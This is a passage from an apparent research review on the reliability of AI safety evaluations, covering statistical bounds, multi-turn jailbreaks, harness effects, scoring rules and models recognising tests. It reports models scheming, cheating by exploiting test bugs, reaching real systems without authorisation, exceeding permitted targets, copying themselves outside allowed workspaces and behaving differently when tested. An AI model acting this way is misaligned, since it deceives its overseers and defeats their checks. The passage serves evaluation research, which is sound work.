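A clean test result puts an upper limit on the failure rate only for requests like those in the test. A model could pass every prompt and still fail on most real requests if the test left those out. Kaur therefore compared the benchmarks AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real messages from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of chatbot conversations. She measured similarity both by the words used and with a neural network that represents a sentence's meaning as a list of numbers. Benchmark prompts had an average similarity of 0.18 or 0.19 to each other and about 0.06 to the real messages.

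The difference between the benchmarks and ordinary conversation doesn't by itself show that the benchmarks are unrealistic, because most people don't ask chatbots for help with crimes. The relevant comparison is with real attackers' requests, and Kaur knows of no large public collection of those. She did find that the two benchmarks differ from each other about as much as they differ from ordinary use, so passing both doesn't show that a model would pass a third.

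Kaur also asks whether a model that refuses a request would refuse the same request in another form. She did not test this herself, but other researchers have got past refusals by putting a request in the past tense, translating it, encoding it or presenting it as role-play. She concludes that benchmark scores are evidence of a general safety property only as far as they hold up under such changes.

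### Independence, scoring and a stable rate

The formulas assume that each prompt is an independent trial, but test writers often produce many prompts from one template, and a model that refuses one of them will probably refuse the rest. A correction from survey statistics divides the number of prompts by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of prompts in a group and ρ is the correlation within it. With groups of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 520 prompts count as roughly 153 independent ones, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 0.57% to about 2%. The problem is worse if the model recognises the test and adopts one strategy for all of it, because every answer then depends on the same decision.

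Even the number of trials can be unclear. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reports four harmful cases among 328 prompts, but the testers had sampled five responses to each prompt. Kaur points out that users receive responses, and that nobody outside the company can calculate the failure rate per response from the published figures. In the nine company documents she reviewed, this was the only result for which she could find the exact numbers of both failures and trials.

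The failure rate also depends on the scoring rule. If the scorer misses half of the harmful answers, finding no failures on 520 prompts is still consistent with a true rate of about 1.1%. A stricter scorer counts more answers as failures, which can raise a category's failure rate above the threshold where testing becomes useful. In Kaur's framework, a stricter scorer can therefore make testing useful in cases where adding a practical number of prompts would not.

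The assumption of a stable rate may be the least realistic. Angell and colleagues gave five small open models the 313 requests in StrongREJECT, without any jailbreaks. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, choosing the most likely next word at every step, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%.

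Some of those extra failures may be scoring errors. A scorer that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer to 63% of requests, even for a perfectly safe model. But whatever the exact numbers, a request may have a failure rate that is tiny but not zero, and a user who can retry will sometimes get a rare failure.

Rewording a request can also change how likely a model is to give a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 paraphrases of each request, without trying to make them more likely to elicit harmful answers. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Microsoft's Phi-4 rose from about one in a million to 19% with the most effective paraphrase.

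### Many attempts at a long task

Retries matter even more when an AI agent has to complete several steps. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, a preprint by Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), reanalyses a test of two Gemini models on a task with four milestones. The original testers started each model ten times from just before each milestone, and all forty runs failed. The reanalysis estimates how many attempts the model could make before its chance of finishing the task might exceed 1%.

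How much a clean test result can prove depends on whether the agent loses its progress when it fails. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, it must pass four milestones in a row, and the test's forty failures cover 185 attempts, counting each try at a milestone as one attempt. If the agent keeps its progress, it needs only four successes in any number of tries, and the same forty failures cover 10 attempts. A developer who cites such a test therefore has to say whether a real agent could keep its progress.

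Both figures also assume that starting an agent just before a milestone fairly tests how it would perform if it had got there by itself, and that attempts do not share a hidden cause. Suppose that in one campaign out of ten a flaw in the target makes every attempt succeed, and in the other nine every attempt fails. A two-step task then succeeds in one campaign out of ten, but treating the attempts as independent would give one in a hundred. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues state that the test doesn't check these assumptions.

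### Estimating failures too rare to observe

Testers can estimate the rate of a rare failure by making it more common and then correcting for the change. Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to do this. They build an unsafe version of the model by shifting its internal activations away from refusal, then sample answers from that version. They weight each harmful answer by the original model's probability of giving it, divided by the unsafe version's probability. If one in ten answers from the unsafe version is harmful, and the original was 1,000 times less likely to give each of those answers, the original's failure rate is about 1 in 10,000.

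With 500 samples they could estimate rates of about that size, and overall they needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling requires. This avoids Kaur's limit for the randomness of a model's answers to a given request, but not for the choice of requests, which testers still have to sample.

The method needs access to the model's weights and a scorer that can recognise harmful answers. The estimate will probably be too low if the original model gives some kind of harmful answer that the unsafe version rarely produces. Angell and colleagues checked their estimates against 10,000 ordinary samples per request, but they left out requests where none of those samples was harmful. Their check therefore provides little evidence about the accuracy of the smallest estimates, one of which is five in a trillion.

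Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) deal with the choice of requests in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They estimate the probability that each request in a small test produces the harmful behaviour. They then fit a straight line to the ten highest probabilities, on suitable logarithmic scales, and extend it to predict the highest probability among a much larger number of requests. In experiments on Anthropic's models, they used 900 requests to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across all their tests of this kind, about a third of the forecasts were too low and so understated the risk.

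The forecasts assume that real requests come from the same distribution as the test requests and that attackers do not adapt to the model. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when either assumption fails. Angell and colleagues also report accurate predictions for "unseen" requests, but they split their paraphrases into two groups at random, so almost every request in the second group was a rewording of one in the first. Neither experiment shows that a forecast would hold for a new kind of attack.

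The assumption is easier to meet after release. Jones and colleagues suggest making the same forecast from live traffic, so a developer can watch the highest probabilities rise and revise the forecast as users change their behaviour.

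## Test results that change with the test conditions

With enough prompts, testers can measure precisely how often a model fails in one setup, but it may fail much more or less often in another. At least eight conditions affect the failure rate: the wording of the prompt, the number of turns in the conversation, the tools and software around the model, the amount of reasoning it does, the number of attempts, any fine-tuning before the test, whether the environment is simulated or live, and the scoring rule. Anka Reuel, who researches AI evaluation at Stanford, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that each step from a single model to a system to several agents adds sources of variance.

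### Prompt wording

Angell and colleagues used paraphrases to show that rewording a request can greatly change the chance of a harmful answer. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that Anthropic warns results can also change when testers switch from multiple-choice to open questions, or just rearrange the answer options.

Instructions also affect whether an AI agent misbehaves on its own initiative. *SchemeArena* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in 400 scenarios for scheming, which means secretly pursuing a misaligned goal while appearing to do the assigned task. In one scenario, the agent audits a bank's security. The researchers could add a long-term goal (ensuring the bank keeps using the agent), a threat (the agent's contract ends if it finds no serious flaws), a hint about how to reach the goal, and a statement about what the bank monitors.

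Without an added threat, long-term goal or hint, the models schemed in 22% to 32% of scenarios. The threat alone added 2 to 8 percentage points, while the long-term goal alone raised the rate to between 74% and 81% in four of the models. Hints had less predictable effects. OpenAI's o1 went from 71% with a light hint to 98% with a detailed one, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet schemed less often with a light hint (63%) than with the goal alone (76%). Telling the agents that somebody monitored their actions but not their reasoning raised the rate by about five points in each of three models, though a rise that small in a single model could be chance.

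These figures are weak evidence of how often agents scheme in ordinary use. Ruan and colleagues kept a scenario only if at least one of four models schemed in it when given the long-term goal and a light hint. This selection inflates all the rates, probably most of all those measured with a goal. They also used another AI model to judge the transcripts. On a sample labelled by people, the judge missed no scheming, and its accuracy and precision were both 83.03%. That combination is arithmetically possible only if it flagged every transcript in the sample, including the innocent ones. The 22% could therefore include many false alarms. The effect of the goal is probably real, though, since it was just as strong in two models that were not used in the selection.

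A test with detailed hints measures a model's ability to scheme more than its inclination, so testers need to report the two separately. Pham (2025) does this for deception between AI agents in *Scheming Ability in LLM-to-LLM Strategic Interactions*, by running each of two games with and without an explicit prompt to scheme.

### Number of turns

Most attackers don't give up after one refusal. Researchers at Cisco, a network equipment company, tested 15 commercial models with about 30,000 single prompts and with longer attacks that built on the model's earlier replies. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) reports that the success rate against GPT-5.4 rose from the low single digits with single prompts to nearly 25% with the longer attacks, and against Gemini 3 Pro from about 18% to 73%. Amazon's Nova models showed the opposite pattern.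 Nova 2 Lite did relatively badly on single prompts, but the longer attacks succeeded against it less often than against any other model, about 8% of the time.

The two tests used different attack techniques, so the extra turns may not explain the whole difference. The multi-turn figures are also less precise than they look. Cisco counted nearly 7,000 attacks, but they came from about 1,400 conversations, or roughly 95 per model if Cisco divided them evenly. With 95 conversations, a rate of 25% is uncertain by about nine percentage points either way.

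Anthropic criticises single-prompt tests for the same reason. Its *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) warns that a safety claim is "only as sound as the eval behind it". Ryan quotes the company as saying that a model may handle the first message well but respond inappropriately by the fifth. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* includes one of Anthropic's examples, in which a user asks for help finding a financially secure partner for a recently widowed relative. Each question looks harmless, but the whole conversation reveals a romance scam.

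Anthropic has one AI model play the user, so that each conversation can develop differently, and fails the tested model if any of its replies is inappropriate. Under this rule, longer conversations produce higher failure rates even if nothing else changes. If each reply had an independent 3% chance of failing, a conversation with five replies would fail about 14% of the time. A failure rate per conversation is hard to interpret without the number of replies.

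### Tools, harness and reasoning effort

An AI agent works inside a harness, the software that gives the model its tools, carries out its actions and controls how much of its earlier work the model can still access. Anthropic's engineers point out that anyone who tests an agent is testing the harness and the model together.

Test conditions can change scores greatly on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives twelve scores for the same model, one for each combination of two harnesses and six levels of reasoning effort. In the Standard harness, Astra had to decide what to keep in its notes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserved Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and condensed the history when it grew long.

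| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Such scores are easy to compare wrongly. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that many people compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored in the Standard harness.

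OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains why Sol did so badly. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and condensed the history, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI recommends testing with these settings because ChatGPT and Codex, its coding agent, use them. This is a good argument, and it applies equally to tests in which a company would prefer a low score. If a hacking test makes a model forget its earlier work, the developer's inability argument will look stronger than it is.

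More reasoning usually raised Astra's score in the Standard harness, but its score was twice as high with no reasoning as at low effort. Testers therefore can't run only the lowest and highest reasoning settings and assume that the scores at other settings fall between those two results. More reasoning can also make a model safer. In Cisco's tests, multi-turn attacks against Grok 4.1 Fast succeeded 88% of the time with reasoning off and about half as often with it on.

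### Attempts and budget

Extra attempts can only raise an attack's chance of succeeding at least once, but they help some attacks more than others. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran eight kinds of attack on three open-weight models. Whether DeepInception or rewriting ranked higher depended on how many attempts each method got and how the researchers arranged them.

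Test results also change with the computing budget. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites a test by AISI on a cyber range, a practice network for attacks. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the largest budget. OpenAI says that testers should call such a score a lower bound and report the expected cost of a success. An attack that rarely works can still be affordable. If it works once in 50 tries and each try costs $20, a success costs the attacker about $1,000 on average.

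### Fine-tuning and safeguards

In a capability test, a model that refuses a task can look unable to do it. Testers may therefore fine-tune the model so that it tries every task. This usually raises the measured ability, though poorly done training can damage other skills. Testers may instead ask for a version without safeguards. For example, OpenAI gave METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates frontier models, both the final GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" version.

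A test of safeguards has to leave them on, but a comparison between models is misleading if only some of them have safeguards on. OpenAI tested whether models given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond the target they had permission to attack. Sol, running without its production safeguards, did so 48% of the time, and Astra did so 0% of the time. The 0% comes from one test design, and a reader can attribute the whole improvement to the model only if Astra also ran without those safeguards.

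### Simulated and live environments

A simulation can prevent harm that a model would cause elsewhere. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes three cases in which a Claude model reached the internet during a test and gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. A sealed simulation would not have shown how much access the model could gain.

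Simulations can also make misbehaviour look too easy. In SchemeArena, GPT-4o simulated the output of every tool, so an action that would have failed on a real server could appear to succeed. Ryan reports that after the incidents with Claude, Anthropic temporarily stopped many tests that gave models internet access. This was sensible, but it made the remaining tests less like deployment.

### Scoring rule

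METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task that the model completes half the time. It measures a task's length by how long a person would need to do it. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model often cheated by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task ruled out. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The time horizon estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored the runs in which the model cheated.

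| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Excluded from the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | over 270 hours | not given |

When a model copies an answer, the result doesn't show whether it can do the task. Excluding those runs left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that mattered most. For a claim about how much damage a model could do, finding the exploit may itself be the dangerous ability. METR considers none of the three numbers robust. It based its conclusion that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend.

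The confidence interval around 11.3 hours covers uncertainty under only one scoring rule. Its upper end is 40 hours, well below the other two estimates. METR adds that the prompts and exact task instructions may also affect how often a model cheats.

Nguyen and colleagues found an even larger effect in jailbreak tests. Keyword matching counted 96.0% of attacks in languages with little training data as successful, while an AI model with stricter instructions counted 2.7%. A keyword matcher typically looks for stock refusal phrases, so it can count a confused or useless reply as a successful attack. According to Kumari, Anthropic notes that strict AI judges may also make mistakes, by overlooking harmful information or rating an answer as safe because it includes a warning.

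Even an accurate count of refusals can be the wrong measure. A model that refuses every question about suicide gets a perfect refusal rate but fails a person in crisis who needs support. Anthropic therefore wants tests to count unnecessary refusals as well as harmful answers. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) presents an index that combines refusals of harmful requests with answers to harmless ones, giving refusals more weight. Test conditions differ between models in this index, because Artificial Analysis tests proprietary models through their companies' own services and runs open-weight models itself without separate safety filters. A motivated attacker would probably use each type of model this way, but differences in scores may then come from the filters as much as from the models.

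### Checking one claim under twelve conditions

Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 can show how a robustness assessment works. The scores are real, but the rest of the example is hypothetical. It assumes that the games measure a dangerous ability and that a safety case relies on the claim that Astra scores below 75%.

Before running any tests, the testers write down the claim, the limit, the conditions and the rule for stopping. Here the conditions are the two harnesses and the six levels of effort. The default is the Standard harness at maximum effort, where Astra scores 62.7% and passes by about 12 points.

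The testers then change one factor at a time. Reducing the reasoning effort never takes the score above 62.7%, so the claim still holds. Switching to the Provider Adapter at maximum effort gives a score of 98.6%, and the claim fails.

Testers also have to vary several factors together. Switching from the Standard harness to the Provider Adapter at maximum effort added 35.9 points, and lowering effort from maximum to low in the Standard harness subtracted 45.2. Adding these two changes gives a predicted score of 53.4% for low effort in the Provider Adapter, which would be a comfortable pass. The actual score was 98.0%, because effort made almost no difference in that harness.

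The twelve runs cost about $359,000 in total. Eight conditions with three settings each make 6,561 combinations, which is too many to run, so testers should begin with those most likely to show that the claim is false. The Provider Adapter run at maximum effort cost $17,332, less than the default run, and would have been enough to answer the question.

If the claim still holds under the declared conditions, a separate team should get a fixed budget to search for worse ones. AISI's red team did this with GPT-5.5's safeguards. It used Codex to build a harness that applied the same jailbreak throughout a conversation, and obtained prohibited content across the malicious cyber requests OpenAI had supplied. For Astra, a search might start from a third harness that ARC Prize tried, in which the model could run code and wrote its own maze solver. The team should repeat its worst result on fresh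 tasks, because the most extreme of many results is partly luck.

The testers report the worst case and the spread as well as the mean. Astra's mean is 71.5%, its worst case is 99.9% and its scores range over 82 points. The mean is below the limit even though half the conditions gave scores above 96%, and no condition scored within eight points of the mean. A wide spread can be a warning even when no result crosses a limit. Cisco recommends a manual review of any model whose single-prompt and multi-turn rates differ by more than 15 points, and more than half of the models it tested meet that criterion.

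The safety margin can be based on how far similar changes moved the scores of earlier models. Without access to the Provider Adapter, the testers could have used OpenAI's experiment with Sol, in which two settings added 25 points. Astra would then have to score below 50% by default, but it scores 62.7%. However, a change can raise a newer model's score by more than it raised an earlier model's. If the limit were 90%, a 25-point margin would let the claim pass, since 62.7 plus 25 is 87.7, even though Astra can reach 99.9%.

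The margin for untested tools or prompts comes on top of the statistical uncertainty. METR estimated a time horizon of 162 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes. A claim that the horizon is below some limit should hold at 350 minutes before anyone adds the margin.

The stopping rule prevents testers from stopping as soon as they get a result they like. They might agree to reject the claim once a realistic condition pushes the score over the limit and a repeat run confirms it. They would accept the claim only after every declared condition has passed with the margin and the search team has used its whole budget. If scores are still rising at that point, as they were in AISI's cyber range, the result is "inconclusive". Under this rule, the testers could reject the claim about Astra after two runs.

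### Which variations count

If testers vary the conditions enough, they can find a case where almost any claim fails. A failure should therefore count against a safety case only if the condition that caused it could arise in deployment or be created by an attacker the safety case has to cover.

The developer in the example has to take the 99.9% result seriously, because OpenAI's own products preserve reasoning and condense long histories. The Standard harness is the more artificial of the two. ARC Prize has good reason to keep it, because it compares models from different companies on equal terms, but a safety case has to cover what this model can do for its actual users. Multi-turn attacks count for the same reason, since anyone with an account can send a second message.

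Which SchemeArena conditions belong in the test set depends on the safety claim. Few businesses will tell an agent to secure its own continued deployment, and fewer still will explain how, so testers can leave out the detailed hints if the claim is that an agent does not scheme during ordinary office work. The hints should be included if outsiders can insert instructions into the files the agent reads. Long-term goals in general are harder to exclude, because companies will want agents to keep customers or increase sales over many months.

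The test budget also has to match the threat. OpenAI warns that safeguard tests with too large a budget can overstate how likely or severe a problem is. An attack that needs $10 million of computing does little to weaken a claim about lone criminals, but it could refute one about hostile governments.

Developers have to judge a scoring rule by how well it fits the safety claim, because deployment has no scoring rule for the test to match. They can reject keyword matching if it counts useless replies as harmful. METR's three treatments of cheating are harder to choose between, because each has some justification and none gives a reliable estimate. Counting cheating as failure gives 11.3 hours, while another treatment gives 71. If a safety case would hold at the first figure but fail at the second, the developer needs a separate argument for counting cheating as failure, and should make it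 before seeing the results.

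## Models that recognise a test

A better harness or a larger budget changes a test result by changing what the model has to work with, but a model that recognises a test may behave differently because it is a test. The system that a safety case is about can therefore change the evidence in the case. Declaring a wider set of test conditions doesn't solve this, because a model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test could pass whatever prompts and tools the testers use, and misbehave only after release.

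Suppose that an unsafe model would sabotage 5% of its tasks in real use, and that testers give it 200 tasks. If it can't tell that they are tests, it would complete all 200 without sabotage about once in 28,500 attempts, so a clean result would be very strong evidence of safety. If it recognises 99% of the tests and behaves well in those, it would get a clean result about 90% of the time. A safe model would always get one, so a clean result is only about 1.1 times as likely from a safe model as from the unsafe one. A reviewer who started at even odds would end up 52.5% confident that the model is safe, and another 200 tests of the same kind would help just as little.

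### Telling, saying and acting

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability or tendency to recognise that it is being tested. A model may be able to tell a test from real use when asked. It may raise the possibility of a test unprompted, in its answer or its written reasoning, which researchers call verbalised awareness. It may also change its behaviour because it recognises the test, and only this undermines the result, because the model may then behave differently in real use.

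A model's ability to recognise tests raises an undercutting defeater for any safety argument that assumes the model behaves in a test as it would in deployment. It weakens the support for the safety claim but doesn't show that the claim is false. A trustworthiness argument depends heavily on this assumption, because much of its evidence is how the model behaved when it had a chance to do harm. A control argument also depends on it if the developer measured how often a monitor catches the model, since a model that recognises the exercise may not try hard to get past the monitor.

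Every inability argument assumes that a low score shows a lack of ability, and sandbagging breaks that assumption. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) warns that bad actors may also cause sandbagging by deliberately training models to subvert tests for dangerous capabilities.

Recognising a test can also make a model look worse than it is. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) point out in *EvalDetectBench* that a model may behave badly because it has detected that nothing in a simulation has real consequences. In an example from *SayDo* (2026), a set of safety tests for models that control robots, a model wrote that it was in a simulated test and that refusing might be the correct behaviour. It then decided that it was probably meant to pour, and it poured.

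### How well models can tell

Needham and colleagues (2025) made the first systematic measurement of how well models recognise tests. As Li and colleagues describe it, they collected 1,000 transcripts of tests and real use from 61 sources and asked nine frontier models which were tests. The score was the probability that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The highest scores were 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of AI agents.

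Li and colleagues ran a similar experiment with twelve mostly newer models and 746 transcripts. They chose up to five questions separately for each model, because questions that worked well on one model could do little better than chance on another. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Within each company's family of closed models, the newest did best. The two experiments used different transcripts and questions, so the difference between 0.83 and 0.89 doesn't measure progress.

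A model that scores well at recognising tests may partly be recognising a style of writing. When six models judged transcripts of one another's real work, they all tended to rate those from Claude models as more like real use than those from GPT or Gemini models. The identity of the model in the transcript explained 11% of the variation in the ratings.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) found an even larger gap between tests and real use. They had GPT-5.2 classify transcripts of its own behaviour. It labelled at least 98.9% of the transcripts in every group of traditional tests as tests, but only 5.38% of those from real ChatGPT conversations. The tests were often recognisable by their format, such as exam-style questions or a request to write a file called "solution.py". Many of the real conversations that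 GPT-5.2 mislabelled as tests seemed to come from people trying out the model or doing school assignments.

A model may recognise a test because the environment is unconvincing or because the task is suspicious. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) separated these causes using AISI's records of its staff working with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They summarised each record as a task, then reran the task in a simulated environment. Three Claude models each compared reruns with real records and tried to pick out the test. Most did worse than chance, and the best, a preview of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time, so the environment was fairly convincing. But the models were much better at recognising tests that gave them an opportunity to sabotage AI safety research, often citing the unusually high stakes.

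Souly and colleagues argue that if a task makes a model suspect it is being tested, this does no harm as long as the model gets the same tasks in deployment, since it would be just as suspicious there. That is true for tasks companies already give to models. But companies have to test models on more dangerous tasks before deploying them to do those tasks, so a model given such a task can reasonably conclude that it is probably a test.

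### Why silence is weak evidence

Developers usually measure verbalised awareness, because another model can search the transcripts for it. The results vary widely. Li and colleagues report that Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for scheming, saw Claude 3.7 Sonnet reason about evaluations in up to a third of runs. They also cite Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the report published with the model, in which the rate rose from 20% to 80% during training. In AISI's case study, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 26.5% of cases without reasoning and 36.3% with it. The Opus 4.5 preview did so in 12.7% and 17.1% respectively. GPT-5 never mentioned it, but AISI could not read its reasoning.

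A model can make fewer unprompted mentions of tests even as it recognises more of them. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison that AISI made for the system card of Claude Opus 4.6. When AISI asked after each interaction, Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of the tests and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%, but unprompted mentions fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. A developer who counted only unprompted mentions would have concluded that the newer model was less aware of tests.

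Silence is weak evidence because models that recognise a test usually say nothing about it. Even if every unprompted mention by Opus 4.6 came from a test that it could identify when asked, it said nothing in about 95% of the tests it could identify. It would have said nothing in all the others, so its silence barely helps to tell them apart. (The question may itself have prompted some of the recognition, so this doesn't show that Opus 4.6 had recognised those tests while it was working.)

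Researchers have therefore looked for signs that a model recognises a test in its activations, the numbers that a network computes as it processes text. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined 3,000 samples from each of six models. At least 93.9% of each model's samples contained no mention of a test, yet a simple calculation on the activations could separate test prompts from real ones. This shows that the network contains the information, but not that the model uses it, because test prompts also differ from real ones in style.

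To check whether such readouts detect recognition itself, Donnelly and colleagues built a model that visibly signals when it believes it is in a test. They trained Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model, on about 164,000 synthetic documents about a fictional family of models that add a section sign (§) to their answers whenever they believe they are in a test. Further training largely stopped the model from discussing tests in its reasoning. When told in the prompt that it was in a test, the model added the sign to 94% of its answers to the harmful requests in HarmBench, and the sign disappeared when it was told that it wasn't.

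The researchers then used three families of readouts to predict from the activations whether the sign would appear. The best readout in each family had a median score between 0.63 and 0.72 across four sets of prompts, on the same scale from 0.5 to 1. On one set, none of the three was clearly better than chance.

The experiment used one artificial model, which produced the sign for nearly all the exam questions in MMLU, a test of general knowledge, but for only 5% of HarmBench's requests when the prompt left the question open. It is therefore better evidence about recognising exams than about recognising safety tests. The readouts' failure is still discouraging, because Donnelly and colleagues regard the experiment as an easy case for them in several respects, given that the model relied on conspicuous cues.

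Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on an open-weight model, concedes that a model's failure to mention a test is not evidence that it is unaware of being tested. Reflection compared how often Beam mentioned tests in safety evaluations with how often it did so in response to WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. The rates were similar except in the jailbreak tests, where Beam sometimes remarked that the user was attempting a jailbreak. The comparison supports only the claim that most of the tests did not provoke more talk of testing than ordinary use does.

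Reflection also ran 320 audits in which Beam had an opportunity to weaken some control over itself. It excluded from the results any audit that a judge model rated as evaluation-aware or that had gone wrong in other ways. In the remaining audits, Beam never resisted shutdown or undermined oversight. In one scenario, however, it began copying itself to an outside workspace so that the copy could finish a job, usually after acknowledging that this was not allowed. Excluding the evaluation-aware audits makes sense, but any audit in which Beam recognised the test without saying so is still in the sample.

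### Whether recognition changes behaviour

A model's ability to recognise tests matters mainly if it affects the model's behaviour. In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported an experiment in which they added reasoning about being tested to models' chains of thought, or removed it. According to Donnelly and colleagues, this changed how often the models took covert actions. The result is stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the models' suspicion directly.

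Knecht and colleagues (2026) made the same kind of edit to the reasoning of open-weight models, but saw small effects at most. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) changed models' awareness of being tested by altering their activations, and the effect differed between models in size and direction. A developer therefore can't rely on an effect size measured in someone else's model. Editing the reasoning also tests only the awareness that a model puts into words. Deckenbach and colleagues (2026) suggest that models which have learned how tests are designed may score as safer without mentioning a test.

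In *SayDo*, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which its reasoning showed suspicion of a test and in 39% of the rest. The suspicion may not have caused the difference, since a model might suspect a test mostly when the hazard is obvious and easy to avoid. *SayDo* finds that suspicion has no systematic influence on outcomes. Even if suspicion explained the whole gap, a model that suspected a test in one episode in five would have a measured rate of 36% where the true rate was 39%. But if it also suspected tests without saying so, the error could be much larger.

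AISI confirmed no sabotage by any of the four models in its case study. A judge model flagged a few runs, but people who read a sample of them found only false alarms. This is some evidence that the models aren't inclined to sabotage safety research, though it would be stronger if the models hadn't been able to recognise the scenarios as tests. Souly and colleagues also acknowledge that they might miss a model that sabotages only when it is highly confident that nobody would catch it.

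### More realistic tests

The most direct remedy is to make tests harder to recognise. In an automated audit, one model simulates the users and tools that the model under test interacts with. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes using more computing power on each step of the simulation. The simulator drafted four versions of its next action and revised each one twice, using criticism from a copy of the model under test. That copy then chose the version that looked most like real use. To measure realism, the researchers showed the model one audit and one real conversation and asked which was more realistic. If it couldn't tell them apart, it would choose the audit half the time.

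| Model under test | Audit chosen as more realistic, before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |

Ahlqvist and colleagues recreated 50 real coding sessions so that the tasks would not give the audits away. Even with the better of their two methods, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 mistook the audit for the real session less than 20% of the time. Older Claude models could barely distinguish AISI's simulation of ordinary coding work from real use. The comparisons used different transcripts, but the results suggest that a simulation may not stay convincing as models improve.

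More realistic audits also changed how the models behaved, which shows that an unrealistic test can create misbehaviour as well as hide it. Sonnet 4.6 refused openly harmful requests but sometimes went along with harm that was part of routine work. GPT-5.5 behaved better than before, because the realistic audits no longer pushed it towards drastic steps such as emailing a regulator. Ahlqvist and colleagues cite a similar result for Google's Gemini agents, whose measured sabotage fell almost to zero when testers used more realistic environments and fewer nudges to misbehave.

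The main remaining defeater is that models still recognise the tests. A realistic audit can also follow its instructions less closely. For GPT-5.5, the score for this fell from 0.88 to 0.73, so a good result might come from an audit that no longer tests the intended behaviour. The method also lets a copy of the model under test influence the test. Ahlqvist and colleagues saw no sign that the copies colluded with the model, but they did not study the possibility.

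### Replaying real use

OpenAI's researchers build tests from past conversations with users instead of inventing scenarios. They remove identifying details, cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages, and have the new model write the next reply. Because the user's words are real, the model has few cues that it is being tested. GPT-5.2 reasoned explicitly about being in an alignment test in 0.018% of real conversations and between 1.2% and 26.8% of traditional alignment tests. On this and two other measures of awareness, the rates in replayed conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use.

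A replay shows roughly how the new model would behave if people kept using it as they used the old one. Williams and colleagues checked this by comparing their forecasts with what happened after release. When the rate of a type of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, forecasts from replays got the direction right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for forecasts from OpenAI's collection of difficult prompts. Their forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better overall than assuming the previous model's rates would continue, partly because many rates hardly changed. The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but there were 35.2.

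A replay can't represent opportunities that the old conversations didn't contain, such as using a tool that only the new model has. Rare harms are another defeater, because a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a 90% chance of not appearing in a replay of one million.

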